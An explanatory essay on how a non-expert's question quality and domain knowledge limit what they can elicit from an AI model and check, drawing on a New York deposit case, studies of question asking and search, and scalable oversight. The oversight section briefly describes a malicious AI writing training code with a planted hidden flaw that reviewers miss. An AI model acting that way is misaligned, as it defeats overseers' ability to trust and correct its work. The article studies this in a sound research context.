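# How the quality of a user's questions limits what they can verify from a stronger AI

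## What it takes to get and check an answer from a better-informed source

People often depend on answers they could not have worked out themselves. A library user asks a librarian, a patient asks a doctor, and many people now ask an AI model such as ChatGPT. They have to get the right answer from the better-informed source, and then judge whether the answer they got is right. Both tasks may require knowledge they lack, which is usually why they asked. Researchers who study libraries, classrooms and web search have worked on parts of this problem for decades. It also matters in AI safety, because the people who train and supervise AI models increasingly have to judge work they could not have done.

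### A tenant's question

Suppose a tenant who paid a $2,000 deposit moves out of an unregulated flat in New York City on 1 June 2026. On 21 June the landlord emails an itemised list and keeps $900 of the deposit to repaint scuffed walls. The tenant asks an AI model whether the landlord may do that.

Tenants take such matters to AI models, with mixed results. *Tenant Uses AI to Beat Down His Landlord in Court* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a south London renter who looked up comparable rents, had a model draft his case against a rent rise, and left the tribunal with a lower rent than before. *60-Year-Old Man Sues OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Cost Him His Home* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that a Danish man is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's advice to withhold rent contributed to his eviction.

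The New York tenant might type, "Can my landlord keep my deposit?" Without the location, the dates or the reason for the deduction, the model can offer only the general rule, perhaps with some exceptions. That rule, as the American Bar Association explains it to the public, is that most leases let a landlord keep some or all of the deposit if the tenant owes rent or has caused damage beyond normal wear and tear. The tenant can confirm this in a minute, but it does not settle whether the landlord may keep the $900.

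A leading version of the question, such as "I scuffed the walls, so my landlord can take the repainting out of my deposit, right?", does more harm. The wording assumes that the dispute depends on who caused the damage, and it invites a yes. A model that accepts the assumption will explain that landlords may deduct for damage beyond ordinary wear. The tenant can check that too, and the statute on the New York State Senate's page *Deposits made by tenants of non-rent stabilized dwelling units* does permit such deductions. Every statement the tenant checks is true, but the conclusion is probably still false for a reason unrelated to the walls.

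The reason is that, under the same statute, a landlord has 14 days after the tenant leaves to send an itemised statement and return the balance, and a landlord who misses that deadline forfeits any right to keep part of the deposit. The deadline was 15 June, and the list came six days later.

A tenant could include the relevant facts in the question: "I left a flat in New York City on 1 June 2026. It is not rent-stabilised. On 21 June the landlord emailed an itemised list and kept $900 of my $2,000 deposit to repaint scuffed walls. Can he keep it, and which law decides?" These facts give the model what it needs to find the deadline, and the tenant can check the answer by reading a section of the statute and counting the days. The location and type of flat can both change the answer. According to the California Courts' *Guide to security deposits in California*, a landlord there has 21 days,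 so a list sent on the twentieth day would be in time. In New York City, the 14-day rule has applied to rent-stabilised flats only since 15 November 2025, according to the New York City Rent Guidelines Board.

A real dispute followed almost the same calendar. In *Cohen v Abruzzo* (2024), decided by New York's Appellate Division, Second Department, a tenant left a house on 24 July 2020 and the landlords emailed their list of damages on 13 August, six days late. The trial judge dismissed the tenant's claim under the deadline rule. The appeal court reversed that dismissal but declined to award the tenant judgment. A decision on FindLaw, a legal database, cites a 2026 case in which a New York court held that a tenant was entitled to the whole deposit because the landlord had failed to provide the itemised statement. A careful answer from the model would therefore be that the landlord has very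 probably lost the right to the $900, though a tenant who wanted certainty would still need to read further.

The tenant knew the address, the dates and the reason for the deduction from the start, but didn't know that the dates mattered.

### Elicitation, verification and question quality

The tenant is a *non-expert*, someone who lacks the subject knowledge to answer the question unaided. The model is the *answerer*, the term for any better-informed party, whether a librarian, a human expert or an AI model. The tenant's *information need* is what they have to find out, whether or not they can put it into words.

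*Elicitation* means getting an answerer to produce the relevant answer that it is able to give. The vague question fails to do this if the model could have identified New York's deadline but did not. If the model had no information about the deadline, the problem would not be elicitation, and rewording the question would not help. The distinction matters because a model can do well on an exam and still be of little use to the people who consult it, a possibility that researchers have examined in a medical trial.

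*Verification* means establishing whether an answer is correct without relying on the answerer's word. Asking the model whether it is sure does not qualify. This definition depends on the result, so it distinguishes trying to check an answer from succeeding. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) instead treats verification as a set of behaviours, such as comparing outside sources, consulting experts and looking up cited references. That definition is sensible for a survey of habits, but it would count the tenant who asked the leading question as having verified the answer, because the tenant looked up the statute and found the rule on damage.

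*Question quality* is how well a question conveys the need, leaves room for the right answer and would expose a wrong one. By asking which law decides, the tenant gets a named section to read and can spot a mistake if that section does not exist or sets a different deadline. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, make this a strict requirement. When a user faces an argument they could not have produced, a check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim however the model responds. In their example, a conference organiser wants to know whether a schedule is free of conflicts. If the schedule has to meet *J* requirements and the organiser tests one at random against fixed records, a schedule with a conflict will fail with probability at least 1/*J*. Further tests raise the chance of catching it. A request for clarification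 may help the organiser decide what to test next, but Zhang and colleagues do not count it as evidence.

*Domain knowledge* is knowledge of the question's subject, in this case the law on deposits. Two other kinds of competence can be mistaken for it. Skill at searching may let a librarian with no training in tenancy law find the statute in two minutes, because she knows how legal databases work. Experience with AI models may have taught a daily user to ask for sources and to avoid hinting at the answer they hope for. Either skill would have helped the tenant, but neither includes knowing that New York sets a deadline.

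Skill with AI and knowledge of the subject are harder to separate when checking an answer than when getting one. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) cites a proposed list of competencies for users of generative AI, which includes the ability to assess whether a model's output is accurate and relevant. Part of that ability is general, such as a habit of opening the links a model supplies. But judging whether a paragraph on forfeited deposits is accurate also requires some knowledge of the subject. Anyone who compares experienced and inexperienced users therefore has to ask whether experience with AI or with the subject made the difference.

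### The same gap in knowledge, twice

The worry about non-experts is that an answer depends on the question, and that asking a good question and recognising a wrong answer each depend on domain knowledge. If all of this holds, a lack of domain knowledge limits non-experts both in eliciting an answer and in verifying it.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same two limits among people who have AI models write software from plain-language descriptions. It describes a "specification gap", where users leave out requirements the software should meet, and a "verification gap", where the finished work is too complex for users to validate efficiently.

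The two limits are more troubling because they are not independent. A person's chance of being misled is the chance that the answer is wrong multiplied by the chance that their check misses an error when there is one. In an invented example, 100 tenants ask about their deposits and 30 get a wrong answer. If their checks catch half of all errors, whatever the cause, 15 tenants are misled. But suppose all 30 answers are wrong because the tenants did not mention the dates. If those tenants have never heard of a deadline and so look up only the rule on damage, their checks catch none of the errors and all 30 are misled. A tenant who does not know that the dates matter will leave them out of the question and will not notice that they are missing from the answer.

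Each claim in the chain is open to challenge. The answer depends less on the question if the model responds by asking which state the flat is in and when the tenant left. A good question doesn't always require domain knowledge, because a tenant can copy a list of relevant facts from an advice page. Zhou and colleagues trace poor specifications partly to the time and effort it takes to spell things out, so a housing lawyer in a hurry might type the vague question too. A poor question is therefore weak evidence of ignorance, and more knowledge would not fix every poor question.

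### Why checking may be the easier half

The main reason to doubt the chain's last claim, that recognising a wrong answer takes domain knowledge, is that checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) states the general principle that "Evaluation is easier than generation". He gives it as one reason for optimism about using AI models to help with alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Football spectators who could not play professionally can tell who is winning, and shoppers can compare two telephones without being able to build either. A scientific paper may take more than 1,000 hours to write, while Leike estimates that its reviewers spend about 12 hours in total assessing it.

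The principle fits the tenant's case fairly well. Starting from nothing, a tenant might spend days reading about housing law before finding the 14-day rule. Once an answer identifies the section, the tenant can read it and count the days in a few minutes. A good answer supplies the domain knowledge the tenant lacked, which is also what the tenant needs to check it. On this view, a non-expert's ignorance mainly makes it harder to get a good answer, not to check one.

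Leike himself gave counterexamples. Buyers of nutritional supplements cannot tell whether a pill contains what the label promises without laboratory equipment, and he thought this helped explain why poor products flood the market. Writing one's own signature is also easier than judging whether a signature is genuine. A mathematics student can check a proposed solution by substituting it back into the equation, and *Ascertaining Learning* (2026) agrees that oversight is easier than generation where such a test exists. But according to the paper, someone who could not have built a model of a growth process can hardly judge whether an exponential or a logistic curve is the right choice, and judging this often takes more skill than building the model, because a convincing mistake is easier to avoid than to spot.

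Some of the disagreement comes from loose use of the term "generation–verification gap", which researchers use for the difference in difficulty between producing an answer and checking it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) points out that the term covers several distinct things. One is computational, where problems are hard to solve but easy to check. Another is aesthetic, where people can recognise great prose that they could never write. Evidence for one kind of gap is poor evidence for another, and neither kind closely resembles a question about deposits, where checking means finding an authoritative text and seeing whether it applies.

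Omissions are harder for the tenant to detect, because a quick check tests only what the answer contains. The reply to the leading question contained a true rule about damage, and the tenant confirmed it. To discover that the reply was inadequate, the tenant would have had to check whether another rule overrode that one. This means surveying the law on deposits, which takes about as much work as answering the question. Leike's principle therefore holds well for false statements that make clear how to test them, but much less well for true statements that leave out the deciding fact, which are the errors a poor question tends to produce.

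### Supervising a model that knows more

People who supervise AI models face the tenant's problem too. Developers train models partly on human judgements of which outputs are good, and people also have to decide whether to rely on a model's work, so someone must be able to tell good work from bad. *Scalable oversight* is the study of how to supervise AI systems reliably on tasks where they may outperform the supervisor. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, describes systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand".

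Amodei and colleagues gave an earlier definition in 2016, describing scalable oversight as making effective use of a limited amount of human oversight, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). Under that definition, a supervisor may be able to judge each output but have too many to review. The later definition adds the harder case, in which the supervisor could spend a week on a single output and still not know whether it was right. The supervisor, or *overseer*, need not be a person. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) allows for any evaluator weaker than the system it supervises, including a less capable AI model.

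Like the tenant, an overseer of this kind must set the task or ask the question in a way that draws out the model's ability, and then judge an answer they could not have produced. Leike's hope about checking is a working assumption here. In a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he described scalable oversight as training AIs to help people supervise, and said a common theme among the various proposals was that evaluation should be easier than generation. Use has lagged behind research. In October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reported no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods in production.

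In some ways the overseer is worse off than the tenant. The tenant can check the model's answer against a statute, but an overseer reviewing new research or a large piece of software may have no independent text to consult. The tenant can also assume that any errors are unintentional, while an overseer may have to allow for deliberate attempts to get bad work accepted. Leike conceded that outputs built to deceive could be much harder to evaluate than honest ones, and gave the example of training code written by a malicious AI system. Someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a hidden flaw in a model, and a reviewer who had never heard of this technique would not think to ask where those numbers came from. Running the code to test it may be too dangerous, and in that case, he wrote, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw.

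## Noticing what to ask

The tenant and the code reviewer both lack the knowledge they would need to think of the right question, let alone word it. Philosophers have puzzled over this problem since Plato, and psychologists began running experiments on it in the 1970s. The experiments support the claim that non-experts can ask plenty of questions, but that fewer of their questions are about how the subject works. People usually draw a broader conclusion from these experiments.

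### The puzzle in Plato's *Meno*

The puzzle in Plato's dialogue *Meno* is an argument that inquiry is impossible. People cannot inquire into what they already know, because they have nothing left to find out, or into what they do not know, because they do not know what to look for. But people do find things out, so at least one of the puzzle's requirements for inquiry must be too strict.

Willard-Kyle (2023), in *The Knowledge Norm for Inquiry*, distinguishes strong and weak readings of the second half. On the strong reading, a person must already know the answer, or at least the nature of what they are asking about, and inquiry looks hopeless. On the weak reading, they need only enough of an idea to say what they want to discover. Willard-Kyle defends a requirement between the two, that a person who inquires properly knows the question has a true answer but doesn't know what it is. The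 claim concerns when people ought to wonder about a question, not whether they can.

The main example is a person who remembers that Jupiter is the largest planet but nothing about the sizes of Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars. This person should ask which of those four is the largest, rather than "Is it Earth or Mars that is the largest of the inner planets?" The narrower question happens to have a true answer, Earth, but for all this person knows, the largest could be Venus.

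Willard-Kyle also notes that it sounds wrong to say, "I don't know whether there is a party, but when is it?", and that people can show off by asking questions, as when a history buff asks a tour guide whether an event fell in Grover Cleveland's first or second term. That question would impress nobody if asking it took only ignorance. Willard-Kyle rejects the narrower rule that wondering about a question is wrong only when one knows it has no true answer, as with why the sun sets in the east. If wondering about such a question were otherwise acceptable, discovering that it had no answer should not make wondering about it wrong. The narrower rule also cannot explain the planet example, where the question does have an answer.

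The tenant's case shows how little this requirement guarantees. The tenant can meet it without knowing any housing law by asking, "Can my landlord keep the $900?" They know this question has a true answer because the landlord either can or cannot. "How late was the list?" is more demanding because it presupposes a time limit. Willard-Kyle applies the norm only to unconditional questions, so the tenant could properly ask, "If there is a time limit, did he miss it?" But they won't think to ask that unless they suspect that a time limit might exist. General questions take very little domain knowledge, while the specific questions that would expose a wrong answer take more.

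### Miyake and Norman's experiment

The best-known experiment on this began with a research seminar on computer techniques at the University of California, San Diego. The seminar was meant for beginners, but they asked few questions, and the more expert programmers came to dominate the discussion. To explain this, Miyake and Norman (1978) proposed in *To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough* that a person needs some structure of knowledge both to form a question and to interpret the reply. Novices lack that structure and experts have no gaps to fill, so the number of questions should rise and then fall as knowledge grows, peaking where a person's knowledge suits the difficulty of the material.

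To test this, they recruited 60 undergraduates who knew nothing about computers or text editors and divided them into four groups of 15. Two groups spent 25 to 50 minutes learning to print, delete and add a line in a text editor called ED. All four groups later studied a different editor, NED, from one of two manuals. The easy manual used non-technical language and taught five commands, starting with concrete examples. The hard manual was written for experienced readers and taught seven commands and three special characters, starting with abstract concepts. Each manual was split across 30 cards of one or two sentences, which the students read one at a time while speaking every thought and question aloud. The experimenter never answered, so that all students with the same manual had the same information.

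Some people talk more than others, so the researchers also measured how many questions each student tended to ask. Before the NED manual, everyone read a deliberately obscure explanation of Owari, an African board game. The researchers replaced twelve students who recognised the game. To get an adjusted score, they divided each student's count on the manual by 1.7 times their count on Owari. The table gives the averages Miyake and Norman reported. A question with a guess is one like "Is NED a person?" rather than "What does NED stand for?"

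| Average per student | Easy manual, novice | Easy manual, trained | Hard manual, novice | Hard manual, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 20.9 | 6.5 | 16.2 | 19.1 |
| Concepts asked about | 15.1 | 5.9 | 12.5 | 15.3 |
| Questions with a guess | 7.0 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| All questions, adjusted | 2.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Concepts, adjusted | 2.1 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Questions with a guess, adjusted | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

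As predicted, novices asked more questions than trained students about the easy manual but fewer about the hard one. This reversal was statistically significant even in the raw counts of all questions (*F*(1, 56) = 12.39, *p* < .01). Miyake and Norman concluded that knowing too little hinders asking questions as much as knowing too much does.

But the two sides of the crossover are unequal. With the easy manual, novices asked more than three times as many questions as trained students. With the hard manual, trained students asked only 2.9 more than novices, and the standard deviation in each group was about 10. With 15 students in a group, chance could easily produce a gap that small. The gap is significant only in the adjusted scores (*F* = 4.73, *p* < .05), which are divided by a baseline, the number of questions asked about Owari. This adjustment happened to favor the prediction. The novices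 who got the hard manual had the highest baseline, 7.2 questions on average against 4.7 to 5.5 in the other groups, so the division lowered their scores the most. Miyake and Norman point out that the baseline differences were not significant and that the crossover also appears without the adjustment. In the raw counts, though, it appears mainly because trained students found little to ask about the easy manual.

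That result is fairly unsurprising, and it is not the one in the paper's title. In his memorial essay *In memory of Naomi Miyake*, Norman (2015) credits Miyake with the idea and the work, and jokes that anyone who has read the title need not read the paper. The title's claim is stronger than the raw counts support. Novices with the hard manual still asked about 16 questions each over 30 cards, and they guessed at answers as often as the trained students did. The design also could not show an inverted U directly, because each manual had readers at only two levels of knowledge, and two points cannot show a rise followed by a fall.

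Miyake and Norman thought novices in the experiment got stuck on the hard manual because it introduced abstractions first, and its examples came too late to help. They thought the concrete examples in the easy manual gave novices a core to build on. If they were right, a non-expert may need a worked example more than a definition before they can tell what else to ask.

### How many questions, and which kind

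Later research went against the prediction that the number of questions follows an inverted U. In the review *Student Questioning*, van der Meij (1994) reported that in nine out of ten studies, the less people already knew, the more questions they asked. He called it unfortunate that researchers still cited the inverted U so widely.

The number of questions people ask is a poor measure of how much information they need. Van der Meij and two students gave a class problems that the pupils could already solve, having got 95% of similar ones right three days earlier. The researchers expected slightly fewer requests for information but got almost twice as many. The best predictor of how much a pupil asked was how much that pupil asked in ordinary lessons. In another of van der Meij's studies, pupils with low self-esteem reported more uncertainty than their classmates but did not ask more questions.

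The setting affects how many questions people ask even more strongly. *Question Asking During Tutoring* (Graesser and Person, 1994) reports on recorded tutoring sessions with 27 college students on a research-methods course and 13 seventh-graders struggling with algebra. Earlier classroom studies had found that a whole class asks about three questions an hour, or 0.11 per student. With a tutor, each student asked about 26.5 an hour, roughly 240 times as many. In a closer comparison, the college students each asked 0.17 questions an hour in lectures on the same topics and 21.1 in a tutoring session of about an hour, over 120 times as many.

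Students ask questions 120 times as often in tutoring as in class, a difference too large for curiosity or ignorance to explain. Graesser and Person name three obstacles to asking in class: students have trouble identifying what they don't know, risk losing face or interrupting the teacher, and have few good examples of questioning to learn from. One-to-one tutoring mostly lowers the second, social obstacle. Beginners in the San Diego seminar had experts in the room but may also have stayed quiet out of embarrassment. A person alone with an AI model probably feels less embarrassment, but still has to identify what they don't know.

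Prior knowledge has a clearer effect on the kinds of questions people ask. In a 1984 experiment by August Flammer and colleagues, which van der Meij describes, people could ask for any information they thought they would need before making a chocolate mousse. Those who knew more about cooking asked more questions about how to organise the task and what the result should be like. Several other studies found the same effect on these higher-order questions.

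The shift can also happen within one person as they learn. Robertson and Swartz (1987), in *Question Asking During Procedural Learning*, had six students enter four sets of data in a spreadsheet program while thinking aloud, and recorded 166 questions. At first, most questions were about something that had just happened, such as "What did I press?" By the last set, students more often asked about actions they had not yet taken, such as "Could I press the delete key to remove that entry?" Six people are too few to establish a general pattern, but the change makes sense because a learner needs some model of how the program works before they can ask what it would do.

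Children who know less also tend to ask vaguer questions when they have to come up with the questions themselves. In *Question asking: To know that you don't know is not enough*, Van der Meij (1990) gave fifth-graders words to define and let them ask nothing, ask a global question or ask a specific one. In one of the two studies, some pupils chose from ready-made questions and others made up their own. Among those who made up their own, pupils with little prior knowledge asked fewer specific questions and more global ones. A pupil may realise that a word is unfamiliar and still be unable to say which part of its meaning is missing.

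Graesser and Person compared the college students' questions with their exam results. In the first half of the course, students with lower scores tended to ask more questions (a correlation of −0.56), but in the second half the relationship almost vanished (−0.12). They found no significant curve in which middling students asked the most or the least. Students who asked a larger share of reasoning questions, such as "why", "how" and "what if", tended to score higher. That correlation was 0.36 in the first half, significant only on a one-tailed test, and 0.47 in the second. The sample was only 27 students, the tutoring covered different topics in each half, and the results do not show that deeper questions caused the higher scores. Both groups of students asked few deep questions, and about 92% of all their questions fell at the shallow end of a standard scale of educational objectives.

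Questions alone are a poor guide to what someone knows. Person, Graesser and colleagues (1994), in *Inferring what the student knows in one-to-one tutoring*, found that the quality of a student's questions was only a marginal sign of understanding, while the quality of their answers was the most reliable one. Replies to "Do you understand?" were very misleading. Graesser and Person cite research on physics tutoring in which weaker students tended to say yes, while better students could identify what they had missed and say no.

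Graesser and Person found that 29% of students' questions were attempts to fill a gap in their knowledge. Of these, 79% followed a contradiction or something the student had trouble explaining, and another 17% followed an obvious gap, such as a tutor using an unfamiliar term. The reply about damage to the walls contained neither a contradiction nor an unfamiliar term, so nothing in it would have prompted the tenant to ask about deadlines.

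### Whether people can learn to ask better questions

People tend to ask more questions if they have to guess the answer first. In van der Meij's 1990 experiments, pupils asked many more questions when they first had to give provisional answers. Guessing probably helps because it commits pupils to a position, makes them check what they understand and eases the embarrassment of asking. A tenant could try this by writing down why they think the landlord may keep the money and then asking about each step. They should probably keep the guess out of the question, since the leading question about scuffed walls went wrong by including one.

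The education researcher Alison King taught students to build questions from general stems that prompted them to compare things, justify claims, trace causes and effects, or evaluate ideas. Students who used the stems to question each other gave better explanations and learned more. Graesser and Person cite King's earlier studies as part of the substantial evidence that training in asking questions improves comprehension, learning and memory of technical material.

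In *Teaching Students to Generate Questions*, Rosenshine, Meister and Chapman (1996) reviewed experiments in which teachers trained students to generate questions about what they read. The students then took comprehension tests on new material. On standardised tests, the median effect was 0.36 standard deviations, which would move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 64th. On tests the experimenters wrote, the median effect was 0.86, enough to reach the 81st percentile. The standardised figure is the safer guide to how far the skill carries over, because researchers may write tests that resemble their own training. That is still a useful gain, and the skill does not depend on knowing the subject in advance.

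These studies measured how well students understood a text in front of them, not whether they noticed something missing from it. They also leave it unclear why the training worked. Van der Meij objected that most studies of this kind do not show whether prompts lead students to wonder about new things or help them express what already puzzled them. Help with expression would do nothing for a non-expert such as a tenant who hasn't thought about the dates. A prompt to wonder might help a great deal, but a general question stem supplies only the form of a question. "What would change if...?" could lead the tenant to ask what would change if the landlord had sent the list sooner, but it could just as easily lead to another question about the walls.

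Someone who knows the subject can also supply the content of the questions. Graesser and Person describe software from the early 1990s that let students point at a word or picture and choose from a menu of relevant questions. College students using it to learn about woodwind instruments asked about 135 questions an hour, five times the rate with a human tutor, though the software gave them no other way to learn. The menu's designers had already done much of the work of noticing what to ask. A user of an AI model can get something similar by asking the model what to ask. However, a user who relies on a menu or a model depends on the answerer to identify what matters, as well as to answer.

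### Whether relying on AI weakens the knowledge that questions need

If good questions depend on domain knowledge, it matters whether people who use AI still acquire that knowledge. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study connected with Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with 52 software developers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to work with a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

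The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of 0.738 standard deviations (*p* = 0.010). Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% reduction, though 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. Anthropic's summary gives average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The developers with AI finished slightly sooner on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.391). All of them completed the second task, whereas four of the 26 without AI ran out of time.

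The largest gap was on questions about debugging (finding and diagnosing errors in code). Shen and Tamkin think this is because the developers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own. This gap is worrying for anyone who later has to check AI-written code. The quiz tested whether people could answer questions about Trio, not whether they could think of good ones. But it is reasonable to infer that the gap also affects what people ask, since a developer who never learned how Trio handles errors is less likely to ask whether the assistant's code handles them.

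Developers who used the assistant in different ways learned very different amounts. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns of use.

| How the developer used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
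| Had it fix or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The developers who asked in order to understand scored about as well as the group without AI, or better. Those who repeatedly asked the assistant to check or fix their code did worst, even though they took the longest. So the number of requests mattered less than their purpose, which fits Graesser and Person's findings about students and tutors.

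These groups are tiny, however, and the developers chose for themselves how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts may have been stronger or more interested programmers to begin with. *When the Scaffold Stays On*, a 2026 study of practice habits, accepts that Shen and Tamkin's random assignment shows an average effect of AI use on later unaided performance, but treats the comparison between patterns of use as descriptive.

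The average effect measures only new learning in a session of about an hour, during which the researchers had told the developers to work as fast as they could. The developers with AI learned less, but they did not lose knowledge they already had. A quiz taken straight afterwards cannot show what they would have learned over months of using Trio at work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of controlled learning studies, which do not observe how people use AI over the long run. But records of real use mostly cover people who are already skilled, and they do not show who is learning what.

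Field evidence has not filled the gap. *When the Scaffold Stays On* reports a change in practice style between cohorts of users that is consistent with AI-assisted practice, but says that its field tests do not establish that AI caused it. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026), a survey of 331 software developers at Microsoft, points the opposite way. In it, 36.9% described using AI to take on work that had been beyond their reach, and some said they had learned new skills with it. Self-reported learning is weaker evidence than a quiz, but the survey covered real work over a longer period. The two findings are compatible if some people use AI to learn and others use it to avoid learning.

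This kind of research may also become harder to do. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite explicit warnings. To be sure that one group worked without AI, the researchers had to switch to a recruitment platform that allowed screen recording.

The recordings also showed people working out what to ask. Some reread the instructions and rewrote their queries several times, and a few spent up to six minutes on a single query. This helps explain why the AI group was not significantly faster. Shen and Tamkin suggest the effort may also have helped these developers understand the task. They expect people to learn even less from tools that autocomplete code or carry out whole tasks as agents, because users of those tools do not have to write a question.

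## Putting the question into words

A person who has noticed what they need to find out still has to express it. Most of the evidence on how knowledge affects wording comes from web search, because search engines record what people type. People word their searches differently when they know the subject, and they find more of what they want. But someone consulting a language model may not need the same skills, because the model interprets words, while a search engine mainly matches them.

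### How experts and non-experts search

In *Characterizing the Influence of Domain Expertise on Web Search Behavior*, White, Dumais and Teevan (2009) compared how experts and non-experts searched the web on medicine, finance, law and computer science. They used records of real searches, about 90 million sessions according to *On the impact of domain expertise on query formulation* (Tamine and Chouquet, 2017). They could not ask so many people what they knew, so they judged expertise by where the searches led. They counted people as medical experts if their searches led to PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and as computer science experts if their searches led to the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society.

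The experts' queries differed in length from other people's and contained more of the field's vocabulary. Their results came from a wider range of websites. Eickhoff, Teevan and colleagues report in *Lessons from the Journey* that experts spent less time on each page and more often went back to an earlier page to try a different link. White and colleagues thought experts might be quicker at reading technical text and finding the part they wanted.

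Experts succeeded more often than non-experts, but only in their own field. *How Users Search and What They Search for in the Medical Domain* (Palotti, Hanbury and colleagues, 2015) explains that a finance expert who searched for medical information did about as well as a non-expert, or worse. This result helps separate domain knowledge from general ability, because if experts did better only because they were cleverer or more practised with search engines, they should have kept some of their advantage in other fields.

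However, White and colleagues used a crude measure of success, counting any session that ended with the person clicking on a result. Someone who clicked on a misleading page, believed it and stopped searching would count as a success. The study therefore provides some evidence about elicitation, but almost none about whether experts were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Palotti and colleagues also object to how the study identified medical experts. By one estimate a third of PubMed's users are laypeople, and medical researchers rely on it more than practising doctors do. When they applied the PubMed rule to a large set of America Online searches, it attributed only 0.004% of them to medical professionals. Counting some laypeople as experts and many doctors as non-experts would probably blur the difference between the groups rather than create one. But the medical "experts"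 may really have been people who read research papers, a narrower group.

Studies disagree about whether experts type longer queries, although later summaries often say they do. In *An analysis of querying behaviors of domain knowledgeable users and novice users* (Zhang, 2015), 35 students carried out 140 searches on genomics. Those who knew more about a topic used more words per query (*p* = 0.001) but did not enter more queries. *The Effects of Domain Expertise on Exploratory Information Search and Topic Learning* (Kang, 2010) reports that in a 2008 study by Duggan and Payne, people who knew more about music and football typed shorter queries and gave up on unpromising pages sooner.

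One explanation is that knowledge helps people choose the right words, however many they need. A geneticist may need several terms to specify a process, while a football fan can type one player's name. Tamine and Chouquet describe a study of 30 family doctors that supports this explanation. The doctors' searches failed mostly because their terms did not match those in the documents, rather than because their queries were too short or too long. The tenant might find little by searching for "landlord kept money for paint" but a great deal by searching for the shorter "itemised statement security deposit".

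Medical libraries have tried to solve the matching problem with controlled vocabularies, which are fixed lists of terms that indexers assign to documents regardless of the documents' own wording. The best known is Medical Subject Headings (MeSH). *Exploring search behaviour across expertise levels* (Russell-Rose and Svarre, 2026) describes a study by Liu and Wacholder (2017) that compared four groups of people who differed in subject knowledge and search experience. People who lacked both used MeSH terms least and had the lowest precision, which is the share of retrieved results that are relevant. People who had both used MeSH terms in about two-thirds of their queries. The list was available to everyone, but a person has to know something about a subject to recognise which term covers their problem.

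### Subject knowledge and search skill

In Liu and Wacholder's study, people who knew the subject but had little search experience achieved the highest precision, higher even than people with both subject knowledge and search experience. This suggests domain knowledge matters more than search skill, at least for getting relevant results from a specialised database. But precision doesn't count the relevant documents a search misses, and experienced searchers often accept some irrelevant results to miss fewer relevant ones.

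Other experiments found that people needed both search experience and subject knowledge. Hölscher and Strube (2000) set people search tasks about the introduction of the euro, compared the effects of web experience and knowledge of economics, and found that successful searching took both. An earlier study by Hsieh-Yee, summarised by Kang, found that subject knowledge made an important difference once people had some experience of searching. Experienced searchers relied more on their own terms when working in their own field. Outside it, they prepared more, watched their progress more closely and tried more combinations of terms.

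These results are consistent if search skill helps people recover from a bad start and domain knowledge helps them avoid one. Some search skill was specific to the search engines of the time. Boxes and Arrows' *Novices Orienteer, Experts Teleport* cites a study from 2000 in which 87% of experts but 47% of novices used formatting such as quotation marks in their queries. Few people need quotation marks to consult a language model, so users who never learned such techniques lose little.

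Experts also know where to look. In a 2001 study by Bhavnani, five experts in healthcare search and four in online shopping did tasks in both areas. They went straight to key sources in their own area, such as the consumer health site MedlinePlus, and followed a plan. To buy a camera, for example, the shopping experts read reviews, then compared prices, then looked for discounts. When they worked outside their area, the experts started from general search tools and often ended up with irrelevant information. Knowing where to look carries over from search to AI better than formatting tricks do. A tenant who knows that housing rights are usually set out in a statute can ask a model which section applies.

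People can acquire these habits as they learn a subject. Wildemuth (2004) followed 77 students as they searched a database to answer clinical problems in microbiology before a course on the subject, at the end of it and six months later. Their most common approach each time was to add concepts to narrow the results. But before the course they chose those concepts less well and made more mistakes when they changed a query, according to Palotti and colleagues. By the end they were adding several concepts together or picking out a few useful ones. Because the same people searched better once they knew more, the study is stronger evidence that knowledge helps than a comparison of experts with novices would be, although the students had also had more practice with the database.

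A well-chosen question can make up for some missing knowledge. In a 2003 experiment by Rouet, which Kang describes, students from two university courses searched for answers to questions the researcher had written. Their strategies depended more on the question than on how much they already knew. Both groups searched quickly and precisely when the question was specific, but took longer and kept looking back at it when it was general. A precise question copied from an advice page could also help the tenant.

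### What carries over to AI models

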